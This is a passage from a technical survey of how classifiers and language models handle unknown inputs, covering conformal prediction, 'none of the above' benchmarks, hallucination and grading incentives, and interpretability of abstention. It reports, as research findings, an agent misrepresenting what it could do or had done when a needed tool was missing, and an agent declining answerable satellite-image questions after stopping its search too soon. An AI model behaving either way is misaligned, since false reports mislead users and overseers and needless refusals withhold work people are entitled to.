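Known inputs can get empty sets too. *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers* (2018) gives the example of a system with an allowed error rate of 20% that returns empty sets for 20% of its inputs. Those empty sets may account for the allowed errors, in which case most of the other predictions are right. In the clinic, a 5% error rate would allow empty sets for about 498 known cases, compared with 40 unknown cases in total. Some popular versions of conformal prediction avoid this by always returning at least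 one label, but then they can't use empty sets to flag unknown inputs.

A system could instead limit the share of its flags that are wrong. *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (2026) gives a method for controlling the error rate among the labels a system reports, with novelty detection as a special case. The base-rate table shows how high the share of wrong flags can be, and it is hard to control when unknown inputs are rare. To catch 38 unknown cases with at most 10% false flags, the clinic's test could wrongly flag only 4 of 9,960 known ones. A weaker test would have to flag far fewer cases, or none, to stay within that limit.

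### A label for everything unseen

An ordinary conformal set can contain only labels that appear in the data, so it always misses a new class. Xie and colleagues calculate that if the target is 90% and new classes make up 0.4% of inputs, the guarantee drops to 89.6%. The average drop is small because unknown inputs are rare, but the set fails on every one of them.

One remedy combines conformal prediction with the Good–Turing estimate. For each input, the system gives a set of possible labels, which can include a "joker" that stands for all the classes nobody has seen. The system includes the joker unless it has enough evidence that the input's class isn't new. The developer divides the total error rate between two kinds of mistake: leaving out the right known label, and leaving out the joker when the class is new. If the developer fixes this division in advance and the data are exchangeable,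 the set contains the right label, or the joker for a new class, with probability at least one minus the total error rate.

The evidence takes the form of a p-value, and a low one counts against a new class. The simplest version ignores what the input looks like:

p-value = (one-off cases + 1) / (all cases + 1) = 41/10,001 = 0.41%

If the developer allows 0.5% for missed new classes, the p-value is always below the limit and the system never includes the joker. It then misses every unknown input, but the guarantee still holds because unknown inputs are so rare. If the developer allows only 0.2%, the system always includes the joker, which doesn't help distinguish unknown inputs from known ones.

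Xie and colleagues therefore add a version that uses the input. It counts how many of the 40 one-off cases look at least as familiar as the new one, and replaces the 41 in the formula with that count plus one. With a limit of 0.2%, the system drops the joker when the count is 19 or lower. A case from a new class is equally likely to produce any count from 0 to 40, so the guarantee allows the system to drop the joker, and miss the unknown case, 20 times in 41, or 49% of the time.

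The joker is also a weaker signal than a flag. It usually appears alongside known labels and means only that the system couldn't rule out a new class. The method can return the joker alone, but the test for this has much power only when rare classes dominate the sample.

In an experiment with photos of 2,000 celebrities, the standard method fell short of its 80% target when the sample was small and many faces were new, while the new method stayed close to it. But the version that performed best uses the data to choose how to divide the errors, and Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee for samples of a fixed size doesn't cover that version.

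*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to language models, whose possible answers nobody can list. Its system asks the model the same question several times and groups answers that mean the same thing. If three of ten answers appear only once, the Good–Turing estimate is a 30% chance that the next answer will be new. The system uses the number of answers that appear exactly twice to estimate how fast this chance is falling, and so whether asking again is worthwhile. The final set of answers can include the label "everything else", and the set covers the correct answer at the promised rate if the questions are exchangeable.

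On a set of school maths problems with a 95% target, this system needed "everything else" for 16% of questions, compared with 61% and 70% for two earlier methods. But the estimate is about what the model might say next, not what is true. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, it has no one-off answers, even though the correct answer is missing. Calibrating on questions with known answers corrects for this on average, but not for any particular question.

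### Limiting errors among accepted answers

Many systems have to give one answer or none, so a set of labels is of little use to them. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, July 2026) limits the selective risk instead. Its method needs a batch of questions with known answers and any score of the model's uncertainty.

For each possible threshold, the method counts the accepted answers and the wrong ones among them. It then computes an upper limit on the true error rate, to allow for luck. The simpler of its two formulas is:

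upper limit = wrong / accepted + √[ln(1/γ) / (2 × accepted)]

where γ is the chance that the limit is too low. If 30 of 1,000 accepted answers are wrong and γ is 5%, the limit is 3% + 3.9% = 6.9%. The other formula uses the exact binomial distribution and gives about 4%. A developer who wants at most 5% errors could therefore use this threshold with the second formula but not with the first. The method picks the threshold that answers the most questions while keeping the limit within the target. If none qualifies, it reports that the target is out of reach.

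Trying many thresholds makes it more likely that one will look good by chance, so the theorem requires the thresholds to be fixed in advance and divides γ among them. The experiments did not use this correction and tried every score in the calibration data as a threshold, which the theorem doesn't strictly cover.

Dong and Shinnou tested seven fairly small language models on two sets of questions, splitting each set at random 100 times. On trivia questions with a 5% target, the simpler formula gave no usable threshold in any split for six of the seven models. The exact formula gave one in every split for four models, which answered between 57% and 72% of the questions.

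With one of the weaker models, Vicuna-7B, the exact formula found a threshold in only one of 100 splits, and the error rate on new questions in that split was 5.7%. This is consistent with the theorem, which limits how often the method returns a bad threshold across all attempts, including those where it returns none. But if a method almost never finds a threshold for a model, there is reason to doubt the few it does find.

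The limit also counts all errors together. If 0.4% of questions are of a kind new to the model and it gets all of them wrong, its total error rate could still be well below 5%.

### Decision risk with a mixed prior

*Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition* (Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev, September 2026) presents a method that treats the kinds of error separately. Before receiving an input, the system assigns prior probabilities, dividing half of the total equally among the known classes and giving the other half to a continuous range of unknown ones. It updates these probabilities for each input and then scores the risk of the decision it has made.

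Suppose the system accepts a photo as a fork, with final probabilities of 70% for "fork", 10% for "spoon" and 20% for unknown. The risk of false acceptance is 20% and the risk of misidentification is 10%. If the system had rejected the photo, the risk of false rejection would be 80%. A fourth term catches blurred photos of known objects, which can look so unlike everything else that the system confidently rejects them. The final score is a weighted sum of the four terms, and the developer tunes the weights on labelled examples that include unknown ones.

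The method ranks decisions so that people can check the riskiest first, but it does not guarantee any particular error rate. In all 12 comparisons on image and audio collections, it ranked decisions as well as or better than the main existing methods. The ranking depends heavily on the weights. On a collection of faces, ranking quality was 0.83 with tuned weights but only 0.44 with equal weights, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 a random one.

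Tuning can also go wrong when one kind of error is rare. In one collection of questions sorted by topic, nearly all the errors were false rejections, so the tuning gave false acceptances little weight. The resulting score had an AUROC of 0.20 for detecting false acceptances, far worse than chance. A system that rarely receives unknown inputs could easily have the same problem.

The prior, which assumes that half of all inputs are unknown, is also a convenience. Erlygin and colleagues report that the underlying model isn't sensitive to this choice, but the choice matters to anyone who reads the output as a probability. An input with an 80% chance of being unknown under their prior has only a 1.6% chance if unknown inputs make up 0.4% of the total.

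### When the inputs change

All of the guarantees above assume that the future resembles the calibration data in some respect. They differ in which changes they can survive.

| Method | What it limits | When the guarantee lapses |
|---|---|---|
| Standard conformal prediction | Sets without the true label | Known classes change in frequency or appearance, or new classes arrive |
| Separate test for each class | Sets without the true label, for each known class | A known class changes in appearance |
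| Conformal prediction with a joker | Sets without the true label, or without the joker for a new class | Known classes change in frequency or appearance, or new classes become more common |
| Repeated answers with "everything else" | Sets that miss the correct answer | The questions or the model change |
| Upper limit on selective risk | Wrong answers among those given | The questions, the model or its settings change |

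Suppose a new infection reaches the clinic, and the share of cases from new classes rises from 0.4% to 5%. The 10,000 old records contain no sign of this rise, so the Good–Turing estimate stays at 0.4%. If the joker test still misses 49% of new classes, it misses 2.4% of all cases, twelve times the 0.2% the developer allowed.

Somebody has to look at new cases to notice such a change. In Yamada and colleagues' system, a person checks every input that the system flags, plus a random sample of those it accepts. The system uses the unknown inputs found this way to improve the score and the threshold, and is designed to accept no more than, say, 5% of unknown inputs. That limit is guaranteed while the unknown inputs stay of the same kind. When a new kind appears, the system can exceed the limit until it adapts.

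The difficulty is again that unknown inputs are rare. For a 5% chance of failure, the proof applies only after reviewers have found roughly 760 unknown inputs. If 0.4% of inputs are unknown, reviewers would have to check about 190,000 inputs to find that many.

The method in *CHILD* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026) requires much less work. It sends a doctor at most 5% of cases, chosen from those near the border between known and unknown, and compares later cases with the ones the doctor has reviewed. On four collections of medical images, with a threshold that accepted 95% of known images, this cut the share of unknown images accepted as known from 72.6% to 60.3%. These tests used the collections' labels in place of doctors' reviews, and unknown images were plentiful. In the clinic, 5% of 10,000 cases is 500 reviews, and 500 cases picked at random would include about two unknown ones.

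## How well language models choose "none of the above"

Adding "none of the above" to a language model's list of categories takes only one more line of instructions, but the option helps only if the model picks it when no other category fits. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models on multiple-choice questions that always included an option to abstain. Removing the right answer from the list made the models abstain only 5 percentage points more often on average.

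### Three test designs

Suppose a question asks for the capital of Australia and lists Sydney, Melbourne, Canberra and Perth. A tester can adapt it in two ways to test abstention, or use a different kind of question.

- **Replace the right option.** The tester swaps "Canberra" for "none of the above", which is now the right answer. This measures whether the model will reject three wrong cities when the list gives it a way to do so.
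- **Remove the right option.** The tester swaps "Canberra" for "Brisbane", or just deletes it, so every city on the list is wrong. If the instructions don't mention abstaining, this measures whether the model objects without prompting, or at least becomes less confident. Many tests do allow it to abstain.
- **Ask an open question that has no answer.** "What is the capital of Antarctica?" comes with no options at all. A person, or more often a second language model, reads the reply and judges whether the model abstained.

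All three can mislead. A model that doesn't know Australia's capital may pick Sydney out of ignorance, which has little to do with how it handles missing answers. A model that always abstains gets a perfect score unless the tester also includes questions whose right answer is among the options. If the instructions demand one of the listed options, the model may pick a wrong one just to follow them. The judge of an open reply can also make mistakes.

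Ordinary multiple-choice scores don't help much in measuring how well a model chooses "none of the above", because a model can do well by choosing the option it ranks highest without checking whether any option is right. It may not even need to see the question. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) gave models the four options from each of 400 legal questions without the questions. GPT-5.6 chose the right option at least 46% of the time under each of five wordings of the instructions, compared with 25% for random guessing.

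### Current models when every option is wrong

Wilcox and colleagues used language models to write 194 questions from research papers about the Arctic. Each question came in two versions, one with the right answer and three wrong ones, and the other with four wrong ones. Both versions also included the option "I abstain from answering", and every model answered each version three times. A perfect model would never abstain on the first version and always abstain on the second. The table shows results for six of the eight models.

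| Model | Abstained, right answer listed | Abstained, right answer missing | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | 11.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | 10.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% | 6.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | 3.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% | 2.5 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | 1.9 |

Only the increases for Astra and Fable 5.1 were statistically significant once the researchers allowed for having tested eight models.

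Astra abstained on 74.1% of questions when the right answer was missing, but it also abstained on 63.0% when the right answer was listed. Its scores imply that, out of 100 questions with the right answer listed, it got about 34 right and 3 wrong. With the right answer missing, it picked a wrong option for 26. So removing the right answer turned roughly 34 correct answers into 11 abstentions and 23 errors. Astra seems to abstain mainly because a question is hard, and much less because the answer isn't there.

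No Arctic expert checked the test's questions, though, so some of the "wrong" options may be defensible. Many of the findings are also obscure, and a model that never learned a finding can't detect that it is missing from the options.

Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, control for whether a model knows the answer. They first gave each model 1,118 maths questions in the normal format, then looked separately at the ones it had solved in every run. They deleted the right option from these, leaving up to nine wrong ones. They told the model to abstain if no listed option was valid, and that it would lose a point for a wrong pick but nothing for abstaining.

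GPT-5 solved 98.3% of the questions in the normal format. On the questions it had solved reliably, it still picked a wrong option 10.2% of the time after the correct one was removed. Claude Sonnet 5 did so 19.4% of the time, and GPT-4.1-nano, a small older model, 45.5%. Lack of knowledge doesn't explain these errors well, because the models had reliably solved the same questions when the correct option was present.

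Maths may be the easiest case, because a model can work out the answer and then look for it among the options. In a set of 340 questions from mixed subjects, GPT-5-mini picked a wrong option for 42.2% of those it had reliably solved, compared with 12.8% in maths. Kim and Jung warn that the two sets also differ in other ways, such as the number of options.

Changing the penalty for a wrong pick from half a point to two points made little difference, but the wording of the instructions mattered more. Gemini 3.0 Flash's error rate on reliably solved questions was 9.1% when the instructions mentioned that there might be no valid option, and 31.2% when they mentioned only the penalty. The scoring was also fairly lenient, because a right answer earned four points and so a guess was worth making whenever it had more than a 20% chance of being right.

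### Plausible wrong options

The models in these tests write out an answer, while decision models return a probability for each option on a list, which makes them cheaper to run for sorting and routing. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (Munot, 2026) tested three decision models in October: Jev from TypeSafe AI, d1 from Liquid AI and GPT-6 Luna Decisions from OpenAI. The models had to choose software tools for a request, passages that support an answer, and the articles of the European Convention on Human Rights that a country had violated.

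Some of the lists contained only random options taken from other examples. Others contained the dataset's own wrong options, which are much more plausible. The table shows how often each model chose "none of the above" when that was the only right answer.

| List | Jev | Liquid d1 | GPT-6 Luna Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tools | 95% | 98% | 93% |
| Random passages | 100% | 100% | 100% |
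| The dataset's own wrong passages | 84% | 88% | 79% |
| The dataset's own articles of law | 37% | 7% | 17% |

The models rejected lists of irrelevant options almost perfectly but did worse when the options looked relevant, much as image classifiers miss unknown classes that resemble known ones. A developer who tests "none of the above" only on absurd inputs will therefore greatly overestimate how well the models use it.

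A model could do badly on the legal test because it is a poor judge of human-rights cases, even if it has no trouble using "none of the above." A case could concern any of the ten articles, and to choose the option, the model has to make the legal judgment that none was violated. That is the correct answer for only 153 of the dataset's 1,000 test cases.

Munot also sent lists with no right answer and no "none of the above" option. Jev and Liquid d1 picked something every time. Their average top probability was lowest for random passages, at 58% for Jev and 49% for Liquid d1, and highest for the articles of law, at 83% and 87%. A threshold of 80% would have accepted many of the wrong answers on the articles of law.

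GPT-6 Luna Decisions refused about 46% of the lists of random options. Munot resent one refused request with small changes, and the model answered when the list included either a fitting passage or "none of the above". In at least this case, the model seems to have refused in place of choosing "none of the above".

### Ranking the options or checking them

Older experiments tested more directly whether models rank options without checking them. In *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) kept only the questions that a model answered correctly whatever the order of the options, then turned each option into a separate true-or-false question. On general knowledge, GPT-4o accepted 95% of the right options but rejected only 73% of the wrong ones. Llama 3 70B accepted 97% and rejected only 42%. The models therefore called many options true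 even though they had reliably picked a different one from the list.

When Wang and colleagues replaced the right option with "none of the above", GPT-4o chose it for about 60% of the questions in both general knowledge and medicine. Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, chose it for 18% and 21% respectively. Showing GPT-4o some worked examples raised its scores to 69% and 68%, so part of the failure came from unfamiliarity with the format.

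Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested the same kind of replacement on 28 models in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*. The most striking fall in accuracy, from 63.2% to 28.5%, was in one small model, Llama 3 8B. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 90.8% to 65.7% and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 90.1% to 60.3%. The phrase itself wasn't the problem, since Llama 3 8B scored 64.1%, about the same as normal, when "none of the above" replaced one of the wrong options.

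People also find questions harder when "none of the above" is the right answer. Tam and colleagues cite an experiment in which students' average score fell from 61% to 42% on such questions. The drop in accuracy is therefore not unique to language models, but that doesn't make a classifier with the same weakness any safer.

Some of the fall may come from bad questions. One asks for the name of an unborn animal that has developed the basic structure of its kind, and the right answer is "a fetus". If "none of the above" replaces that answer, "an embryo" is still tempting because it is the stage just before. Tam and colleagues tried to exclude such questions, but they used GPT-4o for most of the sorting, and GPT-4o agreed with human labels on only 72.4% of a sample.

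Accuracy also depends on the option's exact wording. When "answer not found" replaced "none of the above", accuracy on these questions dropped from 32% to 13% for Llama 3 8B and from 48% to 38% for GPT-4o-mini.

The position of "none of the above" in the list can also matter. In *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026), a test of models that answer questions about videos, Qwen3-VL-8B chose a correct "none of the above" 18% of the time when it came first and 30% when it came third. The models tested were nearly as confident in a wrong option as they would have been in the right one, so a confidence threshold would have helped little. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-7B chose a correct "none of the above" only 3.2% of the time and usually picked a famous name instead. Both Qwen models are small, and the best current models would probably do better.

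Models also choose "none of the above" when a listed option would do. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) asked models what a government should do in various crises, and in one experiment added "none of the above" and let them propose something else. The models chose it in 40 of 136 responses. But the researchers could match most of the proposals to a listed option, and often the model had just combined two options or added a condition to one. If a classifier did this, counting every "none of the above" as an unknown class would produce many false discoveries.

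### Open questions

With open questions, a model has no list to rank and can abstain in any words. Laboratories now report a related score for their newest models, based on questions that have answers the model may not know. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 uses AA-Omniscience, a test that covers 41 topics and doesn't let the model look anything up. Each right answer earns a point, each wrong answer loses one, and abstaining scores zero.

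Mythos 5.1 averaged 0.57 per question. That could mean 70% right, 13% wrong and 17% abstentions, or 78.5% right, 21.5% wrong and no abstentions. According to Anthropic, the model abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave both more right and more wrong answers, so the score stayed about the same. Under this scoring, a guess is worth making whenever it is more likely right than wrong, but a clinic would want a much stricter standard.

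Knowing facts and admitting ignorance are also different abilities. *Behold Mythos!*, a news report on the earlier Claude Fable 5, says the model ranked first on the test's measure of factual recall but only 15th on its measure of how often a model abstains instead of answering wrongly.

The broadest test of questions that have no definite answer is still a 2025 one. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, gathered 20 datasets with more than 35,000 such questions and tried them on 20 models. They sorted the questions into six kinds, illustrated here with mostly invented examples:

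- Nobody knows the answer. (What did Julius Caesar eat on his tenth birthday?)
- The question assumes something false. (When did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize?)
- The answer may have changed since the model's training. (Who is the current champion?)
- The answer depends on taste or values. (Is jazz better than opera?)
- A necessary fact is missing. (How much of a drug should a dog get at 5 milligrams per kilogram, if nobody gives its weight?)
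- The user's meaning is unclear. (When was the Queen born?)

Models abstained almost perfectly on one set of questions about unknowable things, but almost never on a medical set with incomplete patient details. Model size hardly mattered, since Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters did about equally well.

Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, with the ordinary models they were built from. Reasoning training reduced correct abstention by 24% on average. Abstention fell even in maths and science, where the training had improved accuracy. The reasoning models often made up the missing fact and then answered. Sometimes they expressed doubt in the chain of thought but still gave a definite final answer.

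That 24% has become the study's best-known result, but it rests on only two models, and all the replies were judged by a small language model that agreed with human judges 88% of the time. Two papers from 2026 give the claim some support. *PhantomBench* (2026) cites newer work that also finds that reasoning training harms abstention. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports the milder finding that stronger reasoning models aren't consistently better at handling unanswerable questions. These results don't establish that the newest reasoning models still lose a quarter of their abstentions, or that better reasoning has solved the problem.

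In AbstentionBench, instructions that described when the model should abstain increased correct abstentions in both ordinary and reasoning models, without causing many unnecessary ones.

### Agents with no suitable tool

An agent is a language model that can act, for example by searching the web, running code or controlling a robot. It chooses from a list of tools much as a classifier chooses from a list of categories. Sometimes no tool on the list can do the job, and the agent can then call an unsuitable one, or call none and falsely report that the task is done.

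*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of an Anthropic system card from April 2026, describes a test of the second failure. Each of its 500 prompts requires a tool the model doesn't have, such as one for reading files or querying a database. Claude Mythos Preview made nothing up in 84.8% of cases. In the remaining cases, about 76 prompts, it misrepresented what it could do or had done.

Munot tested the first failure with lists of tools. With "none of the above" on the list, the decision models turned down random tools at least 93% of the time. Without it, Jev and Liquid d1 always chose a tool, even from lists of plausible tools that the dataset marks as unsuitable, with average confidence of 80% and 77%. Munot didn't test "none of the above" with the plausible tools, though a real agent would face that situation more often. The results for passages and articles of law suggest that the option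 would work less well with plausible tools than with random ones.

Robots face a similar problem. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5.4, pictures of scenes with instructions to carry out. The models abstained 41.3% of the time when an instruction referred to an object that wasn't there, but only 2.6% of the time when it could have meant more than one object. A robot told to fetch the red cup would therefore sometimes object if there wasn't one, but would almost never ask which one to fetch if there were two.

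The newest agents can also abstain too readily. *EarthRecord* (November 2026) tests agents that use tools on satellite images to answer questions about changes in land. The agents can always reply "insufficient evidence". On 12 questions where that was the right reply, each run three times, ten models each gave it in at least 30 of the 36 runs, while Gemini 3 Flash gave it in only 5.

But GPT-6 Astra also gave that reply in 38.8% of its runs on one group of questions that did have an answer. It usually did so after two or three tool calls, mostly without opening an image. It declined 25 of these questions in all three runs. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of those 25 correctly every time, so for at least those 12, the evidence was available and Astra had stopped looking too soon.

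## Why language models answer when they should abstain, and how training changes it

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this grading rewards guessing, and that models keep making things up partly because developers train and select them for high scores. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

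### The expected score of a guess

If a model has probability p of being right and a wrong answer costs L points, then:

expected score of guessing = p × 1 − (1 − p) × L

Abstaining scores zero. For a model that is 30% sure of its best answer:

| Grading | Guess | Abstain |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 0 = 0.3 | 0 |
| One point off for a wrong answer | 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.4 | 0 |

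If a test has no penalty for errors, a wrong answer scores the same as an abstention, so a guess is worthwhile if it has any chance of being right. If a correct answer earns one point, an abstention earns zero and an error loses L points, a guess raises the expected score only when its probability p of being right is above L/(1 + L). That threshold is 50% for a penalty of one point, 75% for three and 90% for nine. This is Chow's rule on a different scale.

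Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. The first abstains on the remaining 40, and the second guesses, with a 30% chance of being right on each. At one point per correct answer, the first scores 60 and the second about 72. If each wrong answer also loses a point, the second drops to about 44 (60 + 12 − 28), while the first stays at 60.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026, *Nature* version) gives a real example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Both models in the table are OpenAI's. The last column shows right answers minus wrong ones.

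| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | −54.9 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini, although it gives more than three times as many wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues also checked ten tests that popular leaderboards use. Only WildBench gave any credit for uncertainty, and under its instructions "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer that contains made-up facts.

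### Why pretraining produces guesses

Grading explains why models keep guessing, but they start guessing in pretraining, the first stage of training, when they learn to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this training leads to false statements even if every sentence in the collection is true.

The Good–Turing estimate can be applied to facts instead of classes. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, about 20% of future birthday questions will be about people whose birthdays the model has never seen. The model has learned what a birthday looks like, so it answers these questions with a plausible date. Pretrained models rarely get capital cities wrong, because each capital appears in the text many times.

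The proof assumes that the facts follow no pattern, that there are very many of them, and that the model's probabilities are roughly calibrated. It covers only the pretrained model. Later training can teach the model to abstain, so the grading matters.

### Does better grading fix it?

The *Nature* version proposes stating the scoring rule in each question. Its experiment applied a simple fix for guessing to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answers twice, compares the two answers, and abstains if they disagree.

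Without a stated rule, the fix cut GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Under a one-point penalty, the fix raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.28. Stating the rule without the fix raised that score from 0.05 to 0.18. But with penalties of three and nine points, all four models scored below zero without the fix, so they would have done better by never answering.

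This shows that the usual grading penalizes a useful fix and that models respond somewhat to stated rules, but not how much of their guessing comes from leaderboards. GPT-5-mini abstained on 63% of the questions and o4-mini on 3%, though both came from the same company in the same year. A developer can evidently train a model to abstain before the leaderboards change. Kim and Jung's maths test also showed that models don't respond reliably to stated penalties.

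Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state how bad a wrong answer would be. Their three outcomes also leave out hedged answers, such as a guess that the model labels as a guess.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes two other explanations. One is a proof that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. The proof counts any mismatch with the truth as a hallucination, so it doesn't seem to rule out a model that abstains instead of making false statements. The other is that models are trained on human ratings, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that such training can reward confident answers whether or not they are right. These explanations are compatible with the argument about grading, and nobody has measured how much each contributes.

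### Features for familiar names

Evidence suggests that models do internally distinguish what they can answer from what they can't, so the lack of such a distinction probably doesn't explain why they guess. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) examined the internal activity of Google's Gemma 2 models with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

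Researchers asked language models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Across all four subjects, some of the models' internal features were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. One of the features for unknown names was active on "Michael Joordan" and the film "20 Angry Men", but not on "Michael Jordan" or "12 Angry Men".

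The researchers then changed these features to test whether they affected the answers. Boosting the unknown-name feature made the smallest model decline to answer nearly all of 100 questions, and could make it decline a question about a famous player. Boosting the known-name feature made it invent facts about a player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The boosts were also large, about twice the size of the model's normal activity at that point.

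Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the base model, which had only been pretrained, but the features also controlled when the chat version declined to answer. Chat training therefore seems to have connected an existing signal of missing knowledge to a new behaviour, instead of creating that signal from scratch.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, has a similar mechanism and declines by default. Features that represent being unable to answer activate on almost any user question, and features for familiar names switch them off. When the model is asked about an invented athlete, the "unable to answer" features stay on and it declines. Forcing the familiar-name features on makes the model name a sport more or less at random.

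This can go wrong because a model can recognize a name without having the answer. When asked for a paper by a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that the researcher didn't write. The name was familiar enough to weaken the model's default of declining to answer, even though it couldn't recall a paper the researcher had written. A model that sorts customer complaints could make a similar mistake when a familiar product has a new kind of fault.

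Ferrando and colleagues also found a feature linked to uncertainty, which is active on phrases about unknown causes and undisclosed details. In a small Gemma model, it distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73, which is useful but far from reliable.

### The commit-abstain study

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied why a model that contains these signals still answers. They examined ten models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using three sets of questions. The first contains questions with no definite answer, the second pairs questions with passages that may not contain the answer, and the third contains questions that take several steps to answer, some with a necessary document removed.

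They measured each model's preference just before it produced its first token, which is a word or part of a word:

margin = highest logit of any answering token − highest logit of any abstaining token

Tokens that begin phrases such as "I don't know" count as abstaining, and all others count as answering. The margin is the top answering token's logit minus the top abstaining token's logit, so a positive margin means the model is about to answer. On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25, which after softmax makes the top answering token about 26 times as probable as the top abstaining one (e^3.25 ≈ 26).

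The sign of the margin matched what the models then did 97.6% of the time. The margin also separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well (mean AUROC 0.811, range 0.640 to 0.913). But it was positive for an average of 27% of the unanswerable questions, from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst. The models thus had some information about which questions they couldn't answer, but often answered anyway.

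#### Early commitment and late correction

A language model passes its input through a stack of layers. Each layer contains components that add their results to a running total, so the margin is a sum too:

margin = constant + contribution of component 1 + … + contribution of component K

To find the components that matter, Nguyen and colleagues gave each one a setting from 0 (off) to 1 (on). They adjusted the settings to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, then pushed all the settings toward on or all toward off. The components whose settings withstood this push made up a median of 5.2% of the total. The researchers labelled some of these as promoting commitment and others as promoting abstention.

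The commitment components mostly came earlier. The sum rose through about the first 80% of the layers whether the model ended up answering or abstaining. When the model correctly abstained, the sum then fell sharply below zero. When it wrongly answered, the sum kept rising until about 90% of the way through, then fell too late to drop below zero. For example, if the early layers add 6 and the late ones subtract 4, the sum is still 2 and the model answers.

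Strengthening the abstention components up to threefold cut the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised the share of answerable questions on which they abstained from 32.0% to 41.5%. The models still gave wrong answers when the components were strengthened a thousandfold.

Removing the commitment components also made models answer more often, and it lowered the margin's AUROC by 0.17 on average. This doesn't fit the simple picture of an accelerator and a weak brake. These components evidently carry much of the information about whether a question has an answer, as well as pushing the model towards giving one.

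#### A small added policy

Nguyen and colleagues then trained a small neural network to predict, from the contributions of 16 to 64 of these components, whether the model should answer. It was right 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more often than the sign of the margin. The same kind of network gained almost nothing when it used randomly chosen components. On two sets of questions it hadn't been trained on, the average gain was 6.9 percentage points.

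Some of the 12.2-point gain may come from choosing a better threshold than zero, although the AUROC also rose by 8.2 points on the test questions. The best existing method tested was right about 79% of the time, so the improvement over earlier work is much smaller than 12.2 points.

Most of the improvement is in needless abstentions, which fell from 32.0% of answerable questions to 12.7%, making the system more useful. Judging by the reported averages, it still answered about a quarter of the unanswerable questions, only a few percentage points less than before.

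### Unanswerable maths problems

Models that reason before answering have more time to detect a problem, but this doesn't always help. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, gave five reasoning models maths problems that lacked necessary information, such as the definition of an operation. When the models failed, they either made up the missing information or repeated the same reasoning until they reached the 10,000-token limit.

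When the researchers interrupted the circling models and asked for an answer, the models responded "I don't know" at some point on more than half of these problems. They could often explain what was wrong too, although the request for an explanation revealed that the problem was unanswerable. Stronger evidence comes from probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. By the end of the reasoning, probes for most of the models distinguished answerable from unanswerable problems with over 80% accuracy.

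Liu and colleagues used such a probe to monitor the model's reasoning and steer it towards abstaining when the problem looked unanswerable. This raised correct abstentions from 54% to 78% for Qwen3-14B and from 17% to 61% for a smaller model based on Llama. Accuracy on answerable problems fell by about one or two points for these two models.

### Training a model to abstain, or filtering its answers

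Developers can try to get more abstention in three main ways.

- **Examples.** R-Tuning asks the model a set of questions, marks those it gets wrong, and trains it to answer them with an expression of doubt or ignorance. The labels go out of date as the model changes.
- **Rewards.** TruthRL uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out responses and training strengthens those that earn more. A right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. UCPO, a newer method, adjusts the value of abstaining during training.
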